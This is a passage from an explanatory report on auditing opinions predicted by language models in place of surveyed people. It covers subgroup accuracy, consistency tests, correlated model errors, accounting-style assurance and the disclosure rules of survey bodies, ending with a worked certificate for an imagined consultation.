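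The draft argues that models deteriorate substantially for rarer groups such as Black Republicans, but its figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are less clear. The average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for White Republicans, yet the model identified the majority position on only half of the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for White Republicans. The sample included just 121 Black Republicans, so on issues where they were nearly evenly split, chance could decide which side had the majority. The figures better support the conclusion that a model's average error for a large group can be a fair guide to its average error for a small group within it, without showing whether the model identifies the small group's majority position correctly.

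Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, reports a stronger decline. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the firm's first test reproduced national figures on common political questions to within four points, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest. Human survey results for very small groups are noisy, which may explain part of the 30-point error.

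### A benchmark in Chile

Results from Chile are more favourable to the idea that error transfers between groups. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) compared models' answers with a face-to-face survey of 1,482 people, conducted in August and September 2024. They generated 189,696 synthetic answers using four models, 16 questions and two kinds of profile, one purely demographic and one that added political interest and ideology.

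The researchers scored individual answers with the *F1 score*, which has a maximum of 1. It combines how often the model is right when it predicts an answer with the share of people who gave that answer that it correctly identifies. On some questions about trust in institutions, the score was above 0.9. To look for bias, they compared GPT-4o mini's results across town and country, men and women, and four age groups. The only statistically significant difference was that the score was about 0.034 higher for people aged 45 to 59 than for the youngest group.

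The question mattered far more than the group. The score for trust in political parties was about 40 points higher than the score for the state of the economy, and the score for a question on democracy was 18 points lower than the economy score. Question and group together explained 99% of the variation in results that was not due to sampling error, so the score for a particular group on a particular question was usually close to what those two factors would predict. For these broad groups in Chile, an auditor who measured the F1 score among men could have applied it to women without much risk.

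Groups with similar F1 scores can still have different errors in their predicted approval rates. If nearly everyone distrusts political parties, a model that predicts distrust for everyone will score well in every group. Two groups can also have the same score when the model overestimates approval in one and underestimates it in the other. González-Bustamante and colleagues didn't test differences by education or social class, and advise further checks on the distributions of answers.

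The survey itself missed some people. It excluded three areas that Chile's statistics institute classifies as difficult to access, including Easter Island, and more than 900 of the 2,416 people sampled gave no interview. The benchmark therefore can't measure the model's error for either group.

### Richer profiles and further training

A common reply is that these models fail because they know too little about each person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the hope that rich individual data will make simulated people both more accurate and more varied. Shor and colleagues cite an encouraging 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues, whose simulations of real people reproduced their answers to the General Social Survey with high accuracy. Park's team judged that accuracy against how consistently the same people repeated their own answers two weeks later, which is fair because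 it doesn't penalize a model for people's own inconsistency.

More recent tests are less encouraging. Pew's twins had the 71 extra variables and were still off by 12 points. Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (*Science News*, 2026) describes a study that also found that twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are based on. Verasight tried to build the strongest version it could and compared it with its own survey data. Its report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, concludes that the method can recover the overall shape of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but fails on almost everything else, and within subgroups. In market research, Verasight's synthetic answers were off by 19.8 points on average. Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* found that adding data on related behaviour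 reduced some errors, "but not enough".

Fine-tuning on real answers may help more. González-Bustamante and colleagues call it perhaps the most promising option, though they didn't try it. Verasight fine-tuned a model on human responses and still reported problems. The results from social media polls also showed that training on one kind of survey doesn't guarantee better predictions elsewhere.

Even if both remedies work, they help most with people who have already answered. Nobody has 71 survey variables on a person who refuses every survey, and a model fine-tuned on respondents learns how respondents answer. Richer data can also make a proxy test more misleading. Suppose the model's error is 4 points for volunteers with long profiles and 12 points when it sees only age, region and education. An auditor who tests it on the long profiles and assumes the same error for people known only from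 census tables will understate the error by 8 points, even if the two groups hold identical opinions. Before the test, the auditor should therefore limit each volunteer's profile to the kinds of facts that the operator has about people in the target group.

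## Consistency tests that need no human answers

Every test so far compares predictions with real people's answers, but an auditor can also compare an operator's predictions with one another. A *consistency constraint* is a relation that predictions must satisfy if they are all correct, such as the overall figure equalling the weighted average of the subgroup figures. If the predictions violate it, at least one of them is wrong, and the auditor can show this without surveying anyone.

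### Figures that have to add up

Some constraints are plain accounting. Approval in a population is the average of approval in its groups, weighted by their shares *w<sub>g</sub>*:

$$p=\sum_g w_g\,p_g$$

Suppose the model predicts that 80% of the 400 volunteers in opinion group A and 47% of the 600 in group B would approve the medical-sources statement. Asked separately, it predicts 72% approval among all 1,000. The group figures imply 60% overall, so at least one of the three predictions is off by about 6 points or more.

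Arithmetic also limits how opinions can combine. The share of people who approve both of two statements can't exceed the share who approve the less popular one. If 72% approve the first and 75% of those people also approve the second, then 54% approve both. These relations hold for any possible vote matrix, so human psychology can't explain a violation. They apply only when the figures refer to the same wording, response options and date, and the groups include everyone exactly once.

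Checking such relations one at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose the model predicts 50% approval for each of three rival drafts and predicts that nobody approves two of them. Any two of the drafts could split the volunteers this way, but all three together would need 150% of them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes a complete check based on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A set of probabilities fits together exactly when no bettor could combine bets at those odds and profit whatever happens. For a consultation, the bets can concern a volunteer drawn at random. If the model predicts that 72% approve statement A and 75% approve both A and B, a bettor can buy a ticket on A for 72 cents, sell a ticket on both for 75 cents, and keep at least 3 cents. The auditor's computer looks for the most profitable combination:

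$$L(p)=\max_{b}\,\min_{j}\,\sum_i b_i\left(\mathbf 1_{E_i}(\omega_j)-p_i\right),\qquad \sum_i|b_i|\le 1$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is a predicted rate, *b<sub>i</sub>* the stake on it, and ω<sub>j</sub> a possible voting pattern. The indicator is 1 if someone with that pattern counts towards rate *i*. If *L* is zero, some possible population would produce all the predicted rates, so no further test of the same figures can find a contradiction. The real population may still differ from that one.

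The weighted-average test works only if the operator obtained the figures separately. An operator who calculates every total by adding up 1,000 individual predictions will pass it whatever the model predicts.

Separate prompts can easily produce contradictions. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models about abortion and unauthorized immigration, using questions from a 2020 US election survey. They report significant inconsistencies between predictions for groups and for their subgroups, and too few minority opinions within groups. They suggest that a model trained to match people's answers does best by always giving the most common one. In the example, if the group figures are right, such a model would predict approval for everyone in group A and nobody in group B, or 40% overall. Asked about all the volunteers, 60% of whom approve,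 it would predict 100%.

### Rules that real people break

Other constraints come from rules of reasoning. Someone who approves the medical-sources statement ought to reject "An AI assistant may give medical advice without naming its sources". Real respondents sometimes approve both, partly because of agreement bias, some people's tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. Suppose 72% of the volunteers would approve the statement and 38% would approve its opposite. These figures total 110%, so at least 10% would approve both. A model that predicts 72% and 38% is accurate even though its predictions break the rule. If the operator scales them down to total 100%, it will publish 65% and 35%, which are both too low.

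The rule that two versions of a question should get the same answer fails in the same way. When respondents were asked about the invented Public Affairs Act, 24% gave an opinion on one version of the question and 4% on another. A model that predicted the same share for both versions would pass the consistency test even though it was wrong about at least one of them.

Approval of a statement containing "and" can exceed approval of its first half. A volunteer may reject "AI assistants should give medical advice" but approve "AI assistants should give medical advice and name their sources", because the second half removes the objection. However, the share who approve both of two separate statements can never exceed approval of either. An auditor can treat a broken accounting rule like this one as an error straight away. Before treating a broken rule of reasoning as an error, the auditor needs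 to know how often people break it, for instance from pairs of opposite statements among the 200 that volunteers have already voted on.

### Simulated men, women and average people

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, developed a set of these tests to help organisations decide whether a simulation is worth pursuing before they pay for a large survey. They wrote 160 claims on ten topics, including claims about divisive topics such as abortion and claims that nobody should find harmful, such as "A circle is round". Language models rated how much each claim could harm particular groups on a six-point scale. The models answered several times each as a man, a woman and an average person.

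The average person's rating should lie between the men's and the women's. If the men's mean is 2 and the women's is 4, an average of 5 is impossible for a population made up of both. Neumann and colleagues write

$$\mu_{\text{avg}}=\hat q\,\mu_{\text{men}}+(1-\hat q)\,\mu_{\text{women}}$$

and check how often *q̂*, the implied share of men, lies between 0 and 1. They also use a stricter test, in which one share has to fit all claims on a topic. Suppose men, women and the average person rate one claim 2, 4 and 3, and another 3, 5 and 3.2. Both averages lie between the groups, but the first implies that half the population are men and the second implies 90%.

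They applied both tests to six models, four divisive topics and four wordings of the "average" prompt, for 96 cases in total. A case passed a test unless the data showed that it fell short of the threshold. Even so, the average fell between the groups on at least 80% of claims in only 12 cases, and the mix of men and women was stable in only 19. The table gives the number of topics on which each model passed with at least one wording, using a 70% threshold for the between-groups test. The last two columns give the women's mean rating minus the men's.

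| Model | Average between groups (of 4 topics) | Stable mix (of 4 topics) | Gender gap, obvious claims | Gender gap, abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | – | – | 0.45* | 3.42* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | – | – | 0.36* | 2.05* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0.72* | 2.37* |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.12* | 0.43* |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 2 | 0.11* | −0.10 |
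| Llama 3 | 2 | 2 | −0.29* | 0.13* |
| Mistral Large | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Titan Text Premier | 2 | 2 | 0.33* | 0.61* |

*\* Statistically different from zero*

The between-groups test is too strict for models that predict little difference between men and women. A perfectly coherent model that predicts no difference would usually fail, because all three sets of ratings would come from the same distribution and the average person's mean would be in the middle, by chance, for only about a third of claims. The stable-mix test allows for this noise, but it can be too lenient. Titan passed with every share of men from 0 to 100%, which suggests that the test couldn't distinguish one mix from another using Titan's ratings.

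The prompt is another possible cause of failure. Someone asked to answer as an average person may give the most typical opinion rather than the mean. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one role, because it isn't clear that probabilities stated in different roles should agree. An auditor can avoid the problem by always asking the model to answer as a pollster and estimate what share of men, of women and of everyone would approve.

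### Differences between groups that everyone expects

The last two columns of the table compare predictions with common knowledge. The predictions should show men and women agreeing that the obvious claims are harmless and differing on abortion. No model's predictions showed both.

This test depends on statistical significance, which can be misleading about the size of a gap. Neumann and colleagues also collected about 1,600 ratings from people, and their results imply that women rated the abortion claims about 1.8 points more harmful than men did. GPT-4.1 passed the abortion test with a quarter of that gap, and Llama 3 with less than a tenth. GPT-4.1 failed on the obvious claims over a gap of 0.12 points, which would hardly matter to a fact-checker. An auditor should set minimum and maximum sizes for the expected gap before running the test.

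Compared with the human ratings, the three older models, all versions of GPT-3.5, tended to exaggerate gender differences on less divisive topics such as entertainment. The six newer models understated gender differences on all four divisive topics, significantly so in 23 of 24 comparisons. An operator using such a model could report that groups agree when they don't.

Consistency and agreement with people did not go together when the researchers tried to improve the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning on human ratings of 40 claims, the model met both expectations and matched the human gender gaps on every topic, but it passed only 19% of the between-groups checks, compared with 44% for ordinary prompts. When the prompt instead included human ratings of the most similar claims, the model passed 88% of those checks but had no stable mix on any topic. An auditor who chose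 by the between-groups test would have rejected the fine-tuned version, even though it best reproduced the differences between men and women.

### The same prompt after an update

The preprint, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), covers seven models, all from 2023 and 2024. The published version adds GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, the between-groups test and the comparison with fine-tuning. Some figures also changed. For example, the gender gap on abortion for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is 2.09 points in the preprint and 3.42 in the published paper.

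The preprint includes a third check, stability across model updates, which the main text of the published version leaves out. The researchers gave the same prompts to the three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between June and November 2023, the ratings by simulated men changed by 1.25 points on abortion and 2.05 points on claims about Black Americans. Ratings by simulated women on abortion barely changed, so the update changed the predicted disagreement between the sexes. Even on the obvious claims, the ratings by simulated women changed by 0.51 points from the first version to the third. The preprint also cites an earlier test in which two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers to 27% of multiple-choice opinion questions.

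People are unlikely to have changed their minds about whether it is harmful to say that a circle is round. If two versions of a model give different predictions for the same wording, group and date, at least one is wrong. Matching predictions are less informative, because an update can leave an error uncorrected.

### Repeated prompts and second opinions

An auditor can look for the same kind of contradiction within one version by repeating a prompt or reordering the votes in it. Suppose two runs predict whether each of the 1,000 volunteers would approve the new statement, and they differ on 200. One prediction in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 200 of the 2,000 predictions are wrong, and the runs' average accuracy is at most 90%. If one run predicts 66% approval overall and the other 74%, at least one is off by 4 points or more. The auditor should compare the model's probabilities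 or its most likely answers, because votes drawn at random from a 60% probability will differ between runs even if the probability is right.

Operators can hide such contradictions by trying many prompts and publishing only those whose answers agree. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) advises researchers to list the plausible settings before generating any simulated answers. If the operator lists ten reasonable prompts in advance, the auditor can run them all and report the full range of answers.

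Comparing a model with a second one can reveal errors that the first repeats every time. In the Pew Research Center study, for example, the two models erred in opposite directions on a question to Republicans. But models that agree may share an error, and as the section on missing opinions showed, no number of models can establish the true rate without outside information on their accuracy.

Such shared errors are common on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that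 all 37 models it tested got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models picked the same one of nine wrong answers.

A majority vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

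These are questions of fact, so the percentages may differ for opinions. Suppose two models each predict the wrong majority on 20% of statements. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of statements and both right on 64%, so they would be wrong on about 6% of the statements on which they agree. If the second model is also wrong on 60% of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 12% and right on 72%, so agreement reduces the risk of error only from 20% to about 14%. The auditor can measure this overlap on the 200 existing statements, but that requires people's votes.

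### Predictions that pass without any information

A model can pass these consistency tests even if its operator chose its prediction at random. If it predicts 72% approval for every group, it passes the weighted-average test, since any weighted average of 72% and 72% is 72%. It also gives the same result however often the auditor repeats or reorders the prompt. If it predicts 72% for every statement and every combination of statements too, it meets the requirement that the share of people approving both of two statements cannot exceed the share approving either one.

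Predictions that are less obviously empty can also pass the weighted-average test. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) describes three imaginary models that would all pass, since each matches a population's overall distribution of answers exactly. One gives every group the same answers, another exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third has differences of the right size but assigns them to the wrong groups.

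The third pattern resembles what the researchers found in real models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra. They used survey questions on happiness, ideology, religious attendance and trust, and divided people from many countries into more than 600 narrow groups. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median score for matching each group's answers was 0.83 out of 1, but the median for reproducing which groups resemble each other was only 0.06. Some of that mismatch may be survey noise, because results for small groups are uncertain. A consistency test would not have revealed any of the mismatch.

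Tests that use human data can have the same weakness. Researchers often validate a simulated experiment by checking that its effect is close to the human one. If the human effect is small, a simulation that always predicts no effect will pass. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), such a simulation passed on all four registered targets for people's intentions. An auditor can guard against this by running every planned test on a dummy prediction, such as 72% for everyone. A test that the dummy passes can still reject a bad model, but passing it is no evidence of knowledge about people. The dummy fails the test of expected group differences because that test uses findings from earlier surveys.

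### Whether inconsistent models are also inaccurate

Consistency tests are useful despite this. They need only more replies from the model, so an auditor can run them first, and a system that fails badly may not be worth a survey. The tests also cover people whom no survey can reach. Suppose a survey finds 62% approval among the 80% of the country it can reach, while the operator claims 72% for the whole country. Even if all the people it can't reach approved, the total would be 0.8 × 62 + 20, or about 70%. The claim is therefore impossible if the survey's margin of error is below 3 points.

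A test would be even more useful if inconsistency indicated how wrong a model is. Researchers have studied this for forecasts, which pose a similar problem because nobody can check them when the model makes them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on related forecasts, such as the chance that an event would happen and the chance that it would not. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared inconsistency with error once the outcomes were known. They tested forecasters based on eight language models, using ten kinds of check on questions from prediction markets and news articles. They measured inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee, and error by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome,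 which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with error across forecasters. The last column shows whether the same relation must hold for approval rates.

| Check | Market questions | News questions | Must hold for approval rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | Yes |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
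| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| An event and its opposite total 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | No, for opposite statements |
| Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | No |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The check that correlates most strongly with accuracy applies directly to votes, which is encouraging for auditors. In a consultation, the share of people who approve A, multiplied by the share of A's supporters who also approve B, must equal the share who approve both. But the weak result for "or" shows that a rule can be logically binding and still be a poor indicator of accuracy.

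Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 for market questions and 0.38 for news. The combined consistency measure was only slightly more informative than this test, but another measure of inconsistency had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. All these correlations compare whole forecasters, so they may help an auditor choose between two models, but they don't show whether the 72% for one statement is wrong.

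The link between consistency and accuracy can also disappear when a model's forecasts are adjusted to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove particular contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies for inconsistency on forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search, using 1,587 questions from May to July 2026.

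| Remedy | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations of totals |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction either improved accuracy the least or reduced it. The three conflicting approval rates from the start of this section show how that can happen. The adjustment that reconciles them with the smallest sum of squared changes lowers the total from 72% to 64% and raises the groups from 80% and 47% to 83% and 52%. If the original group figures were right and the total should have been 60%, the adjustment reduces the error in the total from 12 points to 4 but adds errors of 3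 and 5 points to the groups. The auditor therefore needs the model's replies from before any such adjustment.

Simple checks may also be becoming less useful for telling models apart. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of its models on two of them: whether mutually exclusive outcomes have compatible probabilities, and whether reaching a higher price is never rated more likely than reaching a lower one. These studies all concern events, and Neumann and colleagues' fine-tuned model suggests that opinions may behave differently. To measure the link between consistency and accuracy in a particular consultation, an auditor can run several models on the 200 existing statements and check whether the least consistent models also make the largest errors on withheld votes.

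## What an auditor can certify, and in what words

Accountants regularly report on figures that nobody can check yet. A company that wants to raise money may publish a forecast of next year's profit, and investors want an independent opinion on it before the year begins. The IAASB, the international board that writes auditing standards, covers this work in ISAE 3400. The standard applies only to financial information, but an auditor of predicted opinions can borrow its method of reporting separately on a forecast's assumptions, preparation and outcome.

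### How accountants report on a forecast

| Part | In a profit forecast | In the operator's prediction | What an accountant may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Sales will grow by 5% | The new statement resembles the statements used to test the model | Nothing suggests that they are an unreasonable basis |
| Preparation | The profit follows from the assumed sales and costs | The 72% follows from the model's 1,000 predictions | In the accountant's opinion, it is correct |
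| Outcome | The company will make that profit | 72% of the volunteers would approve | No opinion, and a warning that the result will probably differ |

The first two conclusions are worded differently because they offer different levels of assurance. An accountant who gives *reasonable assurance* has enough evidence to state a conclusion positively ("in our opinion, the forecast is properly prepared"). With *limited assurance*, the accountant has less evidence and a higher risk of being wrong, so reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a serious error. ISAE 3400 normally allows only moderate assurance on assumptions, because the evidence for them is itself speculative, but an accountant who is satisfied with the evidence may give more. The stricter standard from Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, permits only limited assurance on the assumptions behind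 a forecast.

When an auditor reports that nothing came to their attention, readers need to know how thoroughly the auditor looked. An auditor could truthfully report finding no contradiction in the operator's predictions after running two consistency tests or fifty. The IAASB therefore expects a more detailed summary of the work when assurance is limited, and suggests naming usual procedures that the accountant left out.

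Much of the accountant's work on a forecast resembles tests that an auditor can run on predicted opinions. The accountant recalculates the figures, looks for inconsistencies, identifies the assumptions that affect the result most, and compares the company's earlier forecasts with what happened. But a company eventually learns its actual profit, so it builds up a record of its forecasting errors just by waiting. An operator has no such record unless it pays for surveys.

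Accountants also distinguish a forecast, which reflects what management expects, from a projection, which shows what would happen under assumptions that management doesn't necessarily expect to hold. If the operator calculates its national figure by simply assuming that people who refuse every survey think like everyone else, the figure is closer to a projection. The report on a projection has to state the projection's purpose and warn readers against using it for anything else.

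When something is wrong, the accountant has several options besides a clean report:

- A *qualified opinion* accepts the forecast except for a specified fault. The operator might get one for not disclosing an assumption that strongly affects the 72%.
- An *adverse opinion* rejects it. This would be right if the operator assumed that the model's errors average zero and the auditor had evidence that they don't.
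- A *disclaimer of opinion* means that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion, for instance because the operator had deleted the model's raw replies.

Timing can also force a disclaimer. The IAASB gives the example of a physical process that the accountant needed to observe but took place before the work began. An auditor who arrives in June has the same problem with a claim about what the volunteers thought in March.

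The accountant can also withdraw, and must withdraw or decline the work if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic or the forecast is unsuitable for its intended use. The standard has also supplied key concepts for validating forecasts of greenhouse gas emissions, according to a document from the XRB, New Zealand's board for reporting standards.

### What survey bodies require operators to disclose

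The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) changed its rules on AI in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) counts only human beings as participants and requires researchers to identify any cases they created with AI. Researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data, because those words imply that most of the data came from people. The table applies some of the code's other rules to the operator's claim about its volunteers.

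| What researchers must disclose | What the operator might write about the 72% |
|---|---|
| Whether the sample is random, made up of volunteers, or AI-generated | A language model generated all 1,000 answers, imitating volunteers |
| How the AI generated the responses | The model, the prompt, and the 20 earlier votes it received for each person |
| The number of human responses | None |
| For samples that are not random, how they calculated any measure of precision and validated its assumptions | No margin of error |
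| What task the AI performed and how people validated the output | It generated the responses, and nobody compared them with real answers |

Researchers must publish this information with the results. They have 30 days after a request to supply other details, such as those needed to replicate a statistical model. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a checklist for survey organisations, repeats the requirement to describe how AI generated the responses.

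The wording is less clear for a figure that combines predictions with people's answers. In AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026), the ban on "poll" and "survey" applies to AI-generated data "alone", but the adopted code leaves out that word. An auditor can avoid the problem by giving the number of predictions and the number of people, for example "1,000 predictions, corrected with answers from 100 people".

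ESOMAR, an international association for market and opinion research, has similar rules in the code it issues with the International Chamber of Commerce. The code reserves the word "individual" for humans and defines a synthetic persona as a digital imitation of a person or group (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025). According to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, the code requires researchers to disclose gaps in the research, the role of AI and the extent of human oversight, and to tell the public when they used AI or synthetic data. It also applies to clients and to people who use self-service platforms, so an operator can't leave the responsibility to a software supplier.

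Disclosure under these rules shows the public what the operator did, but not whether the result is right. An operator could disclose everything in the table and still be wrong by 30 points. AAPOR doesn't certify anyone's professional competence and forbids members to cite the code as evidence of their competence. Its *Transparency Initiative* recognises organisations that pledge to disclose their methods, without judging the quality of those methods.

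In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force commissioned by AAPOR (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) goes further, warning of particularly serious risks if researchers use synthetic responses for anything beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work or exploration. It also advises against relying only on language models to evaluate other language models, and against assuming that a model will do well because it did well on another task or in the past. The task force sets no pass mark, so an auditor still has to decide how much evidence a particular use requires.

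### When simulated answers count as evidence

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of defending simulated answers. In *heuristic validation*, researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's answers in some cases, then use the model alone in related cases. In *statistical calibration*, they collect human answers in the study itself and use them to correct the model, as in the prediction-powered correction of a spot-survey. Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploratory work, such as choosing which of many ideas to test on people, but reject it for confirming a claim about people.

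Their argument depends on two conditions, from Ludwig and colleagues, for using simulated answers without correction. One is that the model was not trained on any question in the population the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. This is hard to check because companies rarely publish the training data of their largest models.

The other condition is that replacing people's answers with the model's leaves the averages used in the analysis unchanged. For an approval rate, the average prediction must equal the average real answer. For a comparison between groups, the errors must also be unrelated to group membership, since errors that cancel out in the total can still distort the difference between groups. High accuracy does not guarantee this. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the 95% confidence intervals from a regression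 using its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The operator can't show that this second condition holds for the medical-sources statement without knowing the volunteers' real approval rate. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers who could be confident the condition held would no longer need the simulation.

They also describe a way to get a valid error rate even if the model has memorised some answers. As in a spot-survey of published predictions, the researcher lists all the relevant questions in advance and tests the model on a random selection of them.

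D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, start from the intended use instead. They separate three properties that a synthetic sample may have:

- *Predictive validity* means that the model's answers match those of the same individuals. It matters for filling in missing votes.
- *Distributional validity* means that the answers have the right average, spread and shape. An approval rate depends on this.
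- *Substantive validity* means that relationships in the data are right, such as which age groups or countries are more favourable.

The researchers don't combine the properties into one score, because success on one can't make up for failure on another that the user needs. They tested four models on a 2024 survey of attitudes to AI in all 27 European Union countries. They gave the models each respondent's background and other views, then compared the models' answers with those of more than 10,000 real people. The table gives results for general views of AI and for specific uses of AI at work, such as monitoring or dismissing staff. The answer scale runs from 1 to 4.

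| Model | Error of the average, general views | Error of the average, uses at work | Correlation of country averages, general views | Correlation of country averages, uses at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | −0.26 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.02 | −0.27 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.18 | −0.69 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

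Claude had the smallest errors for individuals, but GPT came closer to the overall distribution of general views. On uses at work, Claude's average was too low, but its predictions captured much of the pattern across countries. An operator could use such a model to guess where opposition will be greatest, but would have no grounds to publish its average.

Both papers accept simulated answers for exploration, and D'Ecclesiis and colleagues regard their framework as complementary to calibration. The papers differ on more demanding uses, for which D'Ecclesiis and colleagues ask for stronger evidence on the property the user needs, without specifying how strong. Hullman and colleagues argue that no degree of resemblance on other questions can guarantee that the model is unbiased on this one.

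The European results support Hullman and colleagues on this point. GPT's average had almost no error on general views, but it was off by 9% of the length of the scale on uses at work, with the same people and the same prompt design. A test on general views alone would have missed that error. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that success on one subject carries over to another. An auditor can therefore use their framework to decide which property to test, but should follow Hullman and colleagues in testing it against people's answers to the question itself, or to questions drawn at random from a list that includes it.

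Even with calibration, no method guarantees an unbiased estimate from one finite sample, and the gains can be small, as they were in the spot-survey experiments. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than another 1,275 human decisions would have.

### A ladder of claims

An auditor can certify several kinds of claim about the operator's prediction. The figures in the table belong to the made-up consultation.

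| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator followed the registered process | Dated deposit of the predictions, frozen model and prompt, raw replies, recalculated total | The 72% itself |
| The auditor found no contradiction among the predictions | A published list of consistency tests, with the result of the same tests on a dummy prediction | The predictions may agree with one another and all be wrong |
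| The typical error on withheld votes was 8 points | All votes on whole statements hidden from the model, with more weight for people who vote rarely | The new statement may be harder to predict, and people who didn't vote may differ |
| In a random spot-survey of the 1,000 volunteers, the error was between 4 and 17 points | Answers collected after the deposit from people drawn at random | People outside the list, and opinions at other times |
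| The majority decision stands for any overestimate below 22 points | The decision rule and simple arithmetic | The overestimate may be larger |

The auditor can give reasonable assurance on most of these claims because each describes something the auditor has checked. The claim about contradictions suits limited assurance, since another test might have found a contradiction.

With each row of the table except the last, the evidence gets closer to the volunteers' real opinion of the new statement. The claim in the last row follows from the gap between 72% and 50%, so it would be true even if the operator had invented the 72%. It becomes useful when combined with a limit on the error. The spot-survey shows with 95% confidence that the overestimate is at most 17 points, which still leaves a majority. The test on withheld votes can't show this. If one of the 200 hidden statements was off by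 24 points, the new one might be too, even though the typical error was only 8.

### Claims that no available evidence supports

Operators will often want to make stronger statements than these. An auditor should refuse to certify the following, however well the model did in the tests:

- **"These people approve this statement."** Only people who have answered can be said to approve it. For the others, a spot-survey supports an estimate of how many would approve if asked, and that estimate doesn't identify them.
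- **"This volunteer would approve."** A model that is right about 80% of people is wrong about a fifth of them, and the auditor doesn't know which fifth. Some people also have no settled answer to predict.
- **"People who refuse every survey also approve."** Any figure for them assumes that the model's error carries over from people who answer.
- **"A majority would have approved in March."** Nobody can now ask the volunteers what they thought then.
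- **"This prediction is accurate because 95% of our predictions are."** A random check limits the share of bad predictions in a list but doesn't identify them.
- **"The model's error is never more than 10 points."** No finite number of tests can establish this for every statement that someone might write.
- **"The public has agreed to this rule."** Agreement is something people do. A correct prediction that they would agree doesn't mean that they have been asked or have had a chance to object.

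The auditor can also refuse to certify a claim that is true but unsuitable for its purpose. If a law requires the operator to consult residents, predicting their answers, even perfectly, doesn't meet that requirement.

### A certificate for the medical-sources statement

Suppose the auditor draws 400 of the 1,000 volunteers at random and, with reminders and payment, gets answers from 380. Of these, 236 approve the statement and 144 disagree or pass. The certificate might look like this.

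| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Conclusion** | If asked, between 55% and 68% of the 1,000 volunteers would approve the statement (95% confidence). The operator's prediction of 72% is too high by 4 to 17 points. A majority would approve. |
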